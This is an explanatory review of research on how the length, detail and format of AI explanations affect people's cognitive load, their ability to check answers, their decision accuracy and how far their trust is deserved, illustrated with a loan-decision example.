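Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, where people hold and combine information while they think. Working memory holds only about seven items, but one item can contain a lot. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced loan officer probably takes in a familiar pattern of debts as one item, while a new colleague has to keep each debt in mind separately.

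Cognitive load theory distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of facts a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as showing the reasons for a refusal in one window and the figures in another. Germane load is the effort of learning something lasting, such as which kinds of file the bank's system tends to get wrong. A shorter explanation can reduce extraneous load, but it doesn't simplify the loan decision itself, and it may leave the employee with less to learn from.

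Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they rely on indirect measures. The simplest is how long people take to read a text or answer a question. A short time is ambiguous, though, because the reader may have understood the explanation at once or stopped reading.

People use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the US space agency, to rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The ratings describe the task as a whole, so they can't show which sentence made it difficult. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) add in *Precision Proactivity* that repeatedly stopping professionals to fill in a questionnaire would disrupt the work researchers want to study.

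Other questionnaires have similar weaknesses. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 18 people text explanations of an AI's advice on planning meals for diabetes. Their average rating of the system's complexity rose from 5.1 before the task to 5.8 afterwards, but the increase doesn't show whether the explanations or the meal decisions were hard.

A third method is to give people a secondary task while they read, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they respond more slowly, the reading is probably taking up more of their attention. This can track load as it changes, but the tones distract readers. It also can't distinguish useful effort from wasted effort, because an employee who responds slowly may be checking a figure carefully or struggling with a bad layout.

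### What makes an explanation slow to use

Lage and colleagues tested how the size of an explanation affects the time people need to use it. They invented aliens with their own foods and medicines so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The explanation was a list of rules about what an alien would want in certain circumstances, such as when it was calm or the weather was sunny. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and a check for distraction.

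Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra item in a rule's result added about two seconds, and each new concept about six. Defining a concept on its own line and then referring to it by name also slowed people down, by about 8 seconds for foods and 13 for medicines, compared with spelling it out inside longer lines. A bank that replaces "high debt and a recent missed payment" with "risk band C" shortens its explanation, but the reader may take longer to understand it because they have to look up what the band means.

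None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports earlier experiments of the same kind and also found a much weaker effect on accuracy than on time. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as slower answers. A busy employee may put speed first, in which case a difficult explanation would probably cause more mistakes.

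In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when deciding whether a changed circumstance would affect the answer than when working out a recommendation from the rules. This supports the argument that counterfactual explanations save people effort, since a letter that tells the applicant what would have changed the decision spares her from working it out herself.

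These experiments measured the effort of using an explanation, not the effort of checking an AI. Participants had to decide whether a recommendation followed from the rules, but never whether the rules were right.

### Reading and checking

Verification cost is the time and mental effort a person needs to check an AI answer. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer. A list of every number in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to check a decision.

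Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether there is a way through, and the AI's answer is yes. Without an explanation, she can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Even in the maze, the check can only confirm that there is a way through. If the AI's path crosses a wall, another path might still work.

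The same kind of explanation can help a reader check an AI's answer in one task and be useless in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, the reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise, the reader still can't be sure, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

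Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 comparisons from earlier research. They looked for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five comparisons in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the 24 in which the explanation didn't allow verification, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. One of the 21 was about lending, and its explanations showed which features mattered most, much as a refusal letter does.

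The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had made these judgements.

Their theory allows for short explanations. They expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze could still help, because the reader would have only a small gap to fill. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect a complete path to one exit to help very little, because the reader would need the shortest path to each. So what a writer can safely leave out depends on the question the reader has to answer. A letter that gives only the reasons for refusing a loan is like the path to a single exit, because the employee also has to consider the reasons for approving it.

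Much of a loan decision can't be verified. The employee can find out whether a debt exists, but not whether the applicant will default. An explanation can at most reveal a flaw, such as a debt that the applicant has already repaid. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps enough. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the employee doesn't notice a problem. Or it may give a bad reason for a correct answer, and someone who notices the bad reason may then reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

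This may be slightly too pessimistic. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, greying out irrelevant words improved people's decisions on some film reviews, perhaps because it made checking easier, even though highlighted words can't prove that a review is positive. Fok and Weld allow for this, since they regard verification as a matter of degree. They also limit their argument to individual decisions, and accept that an engineer or auditor may learn a lot from an explanation that doesn't help the employee.

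### When people think checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, often without realizing it. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, but should have little effect if studying it takes as much work as doing the task.

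A simple rule, which is only an illustration, makes this concrete. Checking pays when

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of catching the mistake) × (loss avoided) > effort

Suppose the bank's system is wrong in one case in ten, an employee who checks catches nine mistakes in ten, and each mistake she catches saves 10 units. The average gain from checking a case is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, so checking is worthwhile if it takes 0.5 units of effort but not if it takes 1.5. If a shorter explanation lowers her chance of catching a mistake to 0.4, the gain falls to 0.4, and checking is no longer worthwhile even at 0.5 units of effort. If the shorter text also reduces the effort to 0.3, checking is worthwhile again, but its net benefit is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and she misses six mistakes in ten instead of one.

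The gain also shrinks as the AI improves. If the system makes one mistake in fifty, the original check is worth only 0.18. The result depends on whose loss one counts. A wrongly refused applicant loses far more than the employee who approved the refusal, so the employee may reasonably skip a check that the applicant would strongly want her to make. The rule also leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting a good answer.

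Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, and used some people's results in more than one experiment. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. The basic explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

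The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the task. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and half of the participants saw the highlighted path while the others saw only the suggested exit. The second varied the difficulty of the explanation by giving a further 170 people the path in words ("left, left, up, right") and comparing them with those who had seen it highlighted. In the fourth, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in half of the mazes and 50 cents in the other half.

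| Comparison | Maze size | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
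| 50 cents instead of one cent | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentages. Where the interval includes zero, the data show no clear difference. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. It also made people's decisions more accurate in those mazes. The written path contained the same information but was harder to use, and in an exploratory analysis people relied on the AI about as much with it as with no explanation. Higher pay also made people accept fewer wrong answers.

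The third experiment made the AI's mistakes easier to see. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer. The path that stopped at the wall is the closest these experiments came to a shortened explanation, and it was not clearly better or worse than the full path. Both groups were very small. A program that can colour the path this way must already be able to detect that the AI has gone through a wall, so it could simply reject the answer.

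The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Each of 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, which earned them 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, which earned them fewer. The lower amount started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. After five choices, the number of credits a person would give up for the explanation was used as its value to them. On average, people valued the highlighted path about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they valued it about 19 credits (just under two cents) more per maze than the written path.

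These experiments support the cost-benefit account well for mazes, but whether it applies to written explanations is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tested it with questions about Wikipedia articles, highlighting the sentence that contained the AI's answer. The effect didn't appear to be large, and they ended those studies early. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs to read, was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. That is reasonable, but the abandoned studies are closer than the mazes to the reading a bank employee does. The highlighted maze paths also always contained the AI's mistake, whereas a summary of a model's reasoning may leave it out.

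When checking each case takes too much time or effort, people may want a different kind of evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine the reasons for individual predictions and asked for proof that the tool had passed clinical validation. A bank employee could sensibly ask for similar proof, but she would learn from it only how often the system is wrong, not whether it is wrong about the applicant in front of her.

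### Effort in real conversations and work

Lepine and colleagues estimated cognitive load from transcripts of long working sessions. They asked 34 finance professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in at most ten hours, with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The users' messages averaged 34 words, and the model's answers averaged 404. Experts graded the reports on 101 subtasks. The researchers estimated intrinsic load from the complexity of each subtask, and extraneous load from how poorly the model's answers matched what the user was working on.

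Extraneous load was more strongly linked to poor work than intrinsic load was. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in extraneous load went with a drop in quality of nearly half a point on a scale up to 5, compared with about 0.15 points for intrinsic load. Among the specific problems measured, switching between subtasks most clearly predicted lower quality, as when the model brought up a subtask the user hadn't asked about. The link between extraneous load and quality was nearly three times as strong among less experienced professionals as among the others, for whom it wasn't statistically significant.

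This is a good reason to remove irrelevant material from AI answers, especially for beginners. It is weaker evidence that clutter causes bad work, because Lepine and colleagues didn't assign people to clearer or more cluttered conversations. A confused user may write confusing messages, get less relevant answers and also produce a worse report. The load figures are also estimates from the text, and nobody measured the load the professionals experienced.

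*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studies more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. It looks for two signs that users had difficulty: repeating an earlier request and asking the AI to clarify a confusing answer. Longer answers were not consistently harder. In both subjects, users were less likely to repeat a request after longer answers.

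In the finance conversations, longer answers went with more requests for clarification when they were dense, meaning that they had many nouns, verbs and adjectives for each function word such as "the" or "of". Among less dense answers, longer ones went with fewer requests. In the statistical model, dense answers led to fewer requests than less dense ones up to about 150 to 200 words, and to more beyond that. This is mildly encouraging for a condensed explanation of a few lines, but Wang and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a general threshold, and the health conversations showed no such pattern.

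Their method detects only difficulties that users reveal. Someone who misunderstands an answer without noticing, or who gives up, may never ask for clarification. An employee who accepts a convincing but false reason for refusing a loan would look like a satisfied user.

People's reports of their own checking fit the cost-benefit account fairly well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. Checking when an answer seems illogical saves effort but doesn't catch wrong answers that seem plausible.

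Some people stop using a model for a task when checking its answers takes too much time or effort. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gave up asking language models for research papers because sorting through the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking an answer takes more time and effort where internet connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive and people have little access to reference sources. An explanation that refers readers to an online database may be almost impossible for a bank's applicant to check on a phone, even if it is easy to check at the bank's head office.

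## How well people decide with short, long or no explanations

Studies before 2025 found that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people working with an AI decided no better when it explained its answers than when it only showed how confident it was. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared simple, transparent models with more complicated or hidden ones in a task about apartment prices. People were better at predicting the output of a simple, transparent model, but they didn't make better use of its predictions. Seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

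Newer experiments use explanations written by language models, and some of them vary how much of the reasoning people see.

### Answer, summary or full trace

In the largest of these experiments, Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the US ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One question asked which of five statements most resembles Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to send the AI at least one chat message about each question. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI got five right, and anyone who copied all its answers would score 5.

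| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average session, in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

The summary made almost no difference to people's scores. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.4 questions to a gain of about 0.2, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The full-trace group clearly did worse than the answer-only group, getting about 0.7 fewer questions right. Its score was also the closest to 5, which is what people would get by copying the AI.

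Both the summary and the full trace raised trust without improving decisions. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, the full-trace group most of all, by 2.44 questions. In a further analysis by Fernandes and colleagues, how interesting and exciting people found the system predicted this overestimation better than how much they trusted it.

Workload scores from the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly. This casts doubt on the idea that a short explanation saves effort, since people found the summary no less demanding than the full trace, possibly because many didn't read the full trace closely. About one in ten people in the full-trace group described it as a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down". On average, people given either kind of reasoning reported less frustration than the answer-only group but slightly more mental demand, and these differences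 partly cancel out in the total score.

The session times are hard to interpret. People who saw reasoning also had to rate it on three scales after every question, which would have lengthened their sessions whatever they read. But both reasoning groups gave these ratings, so the ratings can't explain why the summary group took eight minutes longer than the full-trace group. Fernandes and colleagues report only average times and did not test the differences statistically.

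In the full-trace group, 35% of people said they mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. The share who first worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's was 21% with the full trace and 29% with the summary. These differences favour summaries, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

A more serious problem with the poor result for full traces is that the full-trace group used a different model. The other two groups used GPT-5, but OpenAI withholds its full traces, so this group used the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Both models gave the same answers to the chosen questions, but gpt-oss-20b may have written less clearly than GPT-5 would have. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer, and could answer the question without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped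 by giving people a chance to think first, so full traces may do more harm than the result shows. This is possible, but the button may equally have hurt, if some people misread a rambling trace and never pressed it to check the model's answer.

Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids both problems. The result is good evidence that adding a summary doesn't help people with questions of this kind, though total scores can't show whether people who saw the summary caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

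### Short, medium and long answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate right answers from wrong ones in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test that employers use. One question was whether a short text about the importance of free speech in modern society had to assume that free speech hasn't always been important in a democracy. The correct answer is no, because the text makes no claim about the past.

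Eight of the AI's answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed only the conclusion, so a careful reader could find the mistake by comparing it with the reasoning. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
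| People reject a wrong answer | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| People accept a right answer | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to follow but not enough text to overwhelm the reader. They had predicted this, which counts in its favour. But each question came with only one answer, of one length. With seven wrong answers split across three lengths, each length had only two or three, so a single medium-length answer with an obvious contradiction could have produced most of the peak. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this, because they would be judging the same few answers. The intervals for medium and long answers also overlap.

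It is more certain that people missed many of the mistakes. With short and long explanations, they accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the reasoning shown contradicted the conclusion. Some did notice, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest displaying the steps and the conclusion separately, so that a mismatch is easier to notice.

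Even the longest answers in this experiment were short compared with reasoning traces. At most, the results suggest that 70 words may be better than 45 or 140 for some questions. They can't show how any of these lengths compares with a full trace.

### How the reasoning is laid out

Two explanations of similar length can organise the same reasoning differently. Lim and colleagues tested six ways of doing this with 50 people, whom they recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic in each of six formats:

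- a direct answer, without a request for reasoning
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate chains of reasoning, with a majority vote on the answer
- a plan followed by its execution
- a list of smaller questions, solved in order
- a general template applied to the problem

The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted one mistake into some of the texts. Participants had to name the step with the mistake or say that there was none. At the end, they chose the format that had helped them most in evaluating the AI, though five saw no difference.

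| Format | Named the right step | False alarms on correct texts | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Several chains | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 | 7 |

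The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding the mistake. The percentages leave out people who noticed no mistake or couldn't locate it. Among everyone who saw a faulty text, 21 of 24 correctly identified the faulty step with plain reasoning, compared with 12 of 24 with a plan. That is a large gap for such a small study. It would matter to the bank employee from earlier, who needs to know which step is wrong to decide whether to ask for a payslip or phone another lender.

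The increase in false alarms with popular formats, which Lim and colleagues emphasise, is less convincing, because two false alarms in 26 texts and five in 24 could easily differ by chance. The conflict between what people like and what helps them is also smaller than it first looks. Plain reasoning got only two fewer votes than the plan, and people rated it the easiest format to understand and the one they would rely on most.

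People noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the faulty texts, whatever the format, far better than in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues. This may be partly because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some faulty, and could compare a wrong solution with a correct one they had just read. A bank employee normally gets only one explanation. Participants could also work out the answers to many of the problems themselves.

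The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the experiment can't show whether plain reasoning stays easy to check when it fills several pages. The formats also differed in wording and amount of detail. Still, the results are a good reason to test a layout on people looking for mistakes before adopting it, even if users like it.

### More detail for clinicians

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts in the task, but *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. They classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without help, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system.

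The first version gave only the AI's diagnosis. The second added a probability for each of the three diagnoses, and the third also marked where the tumour seemed to be. The fourth showed where the AI was more and less confident about the tumour's location. The AI had been right on 81% of the images that the researchers used to build it.

Clinicians did better with any version of the AI than without it, but more detail didn't help. They were right about 74% of the time with either the diagnosis alone or the probabilities. Accuracy fell to about 66% when the system marked the tumour and 67% with the most detailed version. The most detailed version was also harder to understand, and clinicians spent about 50% longer on each image than with the diagnosis alone. Trust didn't differ significantly between the four versions.

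*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second paper on what appears to be the same group, reports their mental load. Ratings of mental demand hardly changed between versions, so the slower decisions didn't feel more demanding. Stress was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale with the third version than with the first. The fourth version, which gave the most information, was not the most stressful, and its stress ratings were not significantly higher than the first version's.

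All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, from least to most detail. By the last set they had judged forty images and may have been tired, or the later sets may have contained harder cases. Practice, however, should have made the later versions look better. The fall of seven percentage points is only suggestive until an experiment varies the order, but it does make a large benefit from marking the tumour less likely.

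In the second paper, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer when it gave its diagnosis a confidence score below 90% than when they saw no score, which seems sensible. Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores made clinicians rely too much on the AI and so diagnose less accurately, but this is doubtful. Their figures show a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high scores and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low ones. The larger drop is oddly the non-significant one, which suggests a misprint. If accuracy did fall with low scores, the simplest explanation would be that those images were difficult for both the AI and the clinicians.

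### Different reasons for a loan decision

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a task much like the bank employee's. They asked 288 people, few of whom had any experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that case and its general accuracy, which was 83%. The other four groups saw this information and one kind of explanation:

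- three similar past applications
- a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the loan
- an if-then rule that covered the case
- three altered versions of the application, which served as counterfactual explanations

The researchers had expected the bar chart to work best. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had decided in advance to count a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was below 0.01. The p-value was 0.035 for the bar chart and 0.015 for the counterfactuals, so the main test did not establish that any kind of explanation improved decisions.

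In further analyses that they had not planned, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. On the log-odds scale of their statistical model, where zero means no effect, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by only 0.03 when it was right. If this effect is real, counterfactuals would help the bank employee catch wrong recommendations without making her reject correct ones.

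These results call for caution because researchers who run many unplanned tests are likely to find some apparent effects by chance. The model also seems to compare each group with the people who had no AI, so the figures don't show how much counterfactuals add to a recommendation.

People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar chart. Yet when the AI was right, they rated the decision as easier with counterfactuals, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Each participant saw a table of three altered applications with the changed values highlighted, which is quite a lot more to read than the two-sentence letters Wachter and colleagues had in mind in 2017. One participant liked "going through scenarios" because it showed which features mattered most.

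The AI's confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. People followed the AI more often when it was confident, and found those decisions easier. But the researchers had deliberately chosen the eight applications so that the AI was wrong in two of the four high-confidence cases and only one of the four low-confidence cases. A confidence score is short and easy to use, but in this experiment it was a poor guide to which recommendations to accept.

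Cau and Spano also tested whether people who enjoy demanding mental work benefit more from explanations. They found no difference in accuracy or difficulty between these people and other participants, so the weak results probably don't come from recruiting people who dislike thinking hard.

### When an explanation can reveal a mistake

Whether people can check an explanation seems to matter more for good decisions than how persuasive it is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles were similar in length.

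None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People who read one followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations probably couldn't have helped much here, because a student's study time and health don't determine whether he will pass.

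Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit in one task and none in another. In the first task, people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

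The second task used LSAT questions, with 80 people in four groups. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
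| A probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the language model's explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

This result conflicts with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which a summary of GPT-5's reasoning made no difference on LSAT questions. Part of the contrast comes from the groups that saw only the AI's answer. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, that group would have scored higher by copying the AI every time, whereas in the larger Fernandes experiment it beat the AI. Each of Cohen's groups had only 20 people, so a few unusually weak or strong participants could have widened the gap between groups, though they probably didn't create all of it.

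The texts also had different purposes. Cohen and colleagues had the model write a rationale for its answer, whereas Fernandes and colleagues showed a summary of the model's reasoning trace. A summary can describe what the model considered but omit the argument that settles the question. A reader can check each claim in a rationale against the passage and notice if a step doesn't follow. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people check the answer, but nobody has compared the two kinds of text directly.

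Researchers can train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a human or an AI wrote a text. They were right 50.2% of the time when they saw only the text, and 63.8% of the time when they also saw explanations from a model trained on records of human decisions. With five other kinds of explanation, they were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time.

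The same training worked much less well, giving only 55.2%, when a language model made the decisions in place of people. The language model was right 76.4% of the time with ordinary explanations, but real people given those explanations were close to guessing. Developers who test explanations on simulated readers could therefore greatly overestimate how useful the explanations are to people.

### What these studies imply about the best amount

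None of these experiments took one model's explanation of one answer and changed only its length. In most of them, something else changed too.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, full trace | Full trace with summary or answer alone | The model and the button |
| Fernandes and colleagues, summary | Summary with answer alone | Extra ratings after each question |
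| Friedman and colleagues | Length | The questions |
| Lim and colleagues | Layout | Wording and detail |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Amount of detail | Position in a fixed order |
| Cau and Spano | Kind of reason | Amount of information on the screen |
| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasiveness | Exaggerated language |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Explanation with answer alone | Very little, but the groups were small |

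It would therefore be a mistake to tell designers to aim for 70 words or any other length. Ordinary users show no sign of deciding better with a full trace than with a summary, and some sign of deciding worse. A summary isn't clearly better than the answer alone either, so a company that adds one shouldn't assume that its users will catch more mistakes. The largest gains, in the LSAT experiment and with the model trained on human decisions, came from changing what the explanation contained.

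The best length for an explanation probably depends on which sentences would reveal a mistake. For an LSAT question, a few sentences may contain the whole argument, and cutting one could hide the flaw. For a loan, the most useful sentence might be the one that lists a £12,000 debt, because the employee can check it. Three more sentences about general risk would give her nothing else to check. This would explain why both very short and fairly long explanations can fail, but it is only a hypothesis, because none of the experiments varied whether the explanation included the faulty step.

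The best format also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

decision accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where a is how often people accept its right answers, and r is how often they find the right answer when it is wrong. In a second experiment with visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, a was 84.2% and r was 16.2% with written explanations. With probabilities instead, a was 75.8% and r was 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, but they illustrate the trade-off.

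| Share of answers the AI gets right | Written explanation | Probabilities | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the experiment | 57.0% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 95.0% |

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, written explanations would become the better choice once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time, simply because they make people agree with it more. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would do best to accept all its answers, unless its rare mistakes were very serious. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong on 37.5% to 50% of the questions, far more often than current models are on many everyday tasks. The results therefore don't predict how well people will decide in ordinary use, and the same is true of the results from the film reviews that Lai and colleagues used.

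In a better experiment, researchers would take full traces from a single model, including some with mistakes, and cut each one to several lengths. They would assign the lengths at random, with every question appearing at every length, and record whether each cut removed the faulty step. They would also need many more wrong answers than the seven Friedman and colleagues used, and should report a and r separately so that a bank could calculate the result for its own system's error rate.

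## When the trust an explanation produces is deserved

An explanation can make a bank employee trust the AI system more while making her worse at noticing its mistakes. To find out whether the extra trust is deserved, researchers have to examine her responses to correct and incorrect recommendations separately.

### Measuring deserved trust

Trust counts as deserved here when a person accepts the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. This is easier to observe than the cause of the trust. If the employee accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, her trust isn't based on their quality.

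Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing 100 applications and is right about 90 of them. The employee reviews all 100, either with or without explanations.

| | Accepts a right recommendation | Rejects a right one | Accepts a wrong one | Rejects a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| With explanations | 88 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

With explanations, she relies on the system more, accepting 95 recommendations instead of 83, and makes 91 correct decisions instead of 87. But she also lets seven wrong refusals through instead of three. A bank that tracked only her overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, and would miss that four more applicants were wrongly refused loans.

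Overall accuracy hides the problem because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. A simple measure that doesn't depend on the mix is

acceptance gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones has a gap of 100 percentage points between the two acceptance rates, and someone who accepts everything has a gap of zero. With explanations, the employee's gap falls from 59 points (89% of correct answers minus 30% of wrong ones) to 28 points (98% minus 70%). An explanation that raises both rates equally makes people more trusting but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The higher trust ratings that Fernandes and colleagues found with traces and summaries are therefore not a benefit in themselves.

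*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between relying on an answer, doubting it and checking it. An employee may doubt a recommendation but have no time to check it, or she may check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies the paper reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. So when an explanation fails to help, it is often unclear whether people never suspected an error or suspected one but couldn't find it.

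### Early studies of trust ratings

Some early evidence suggests that an explanation needs very little content to raise trust. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

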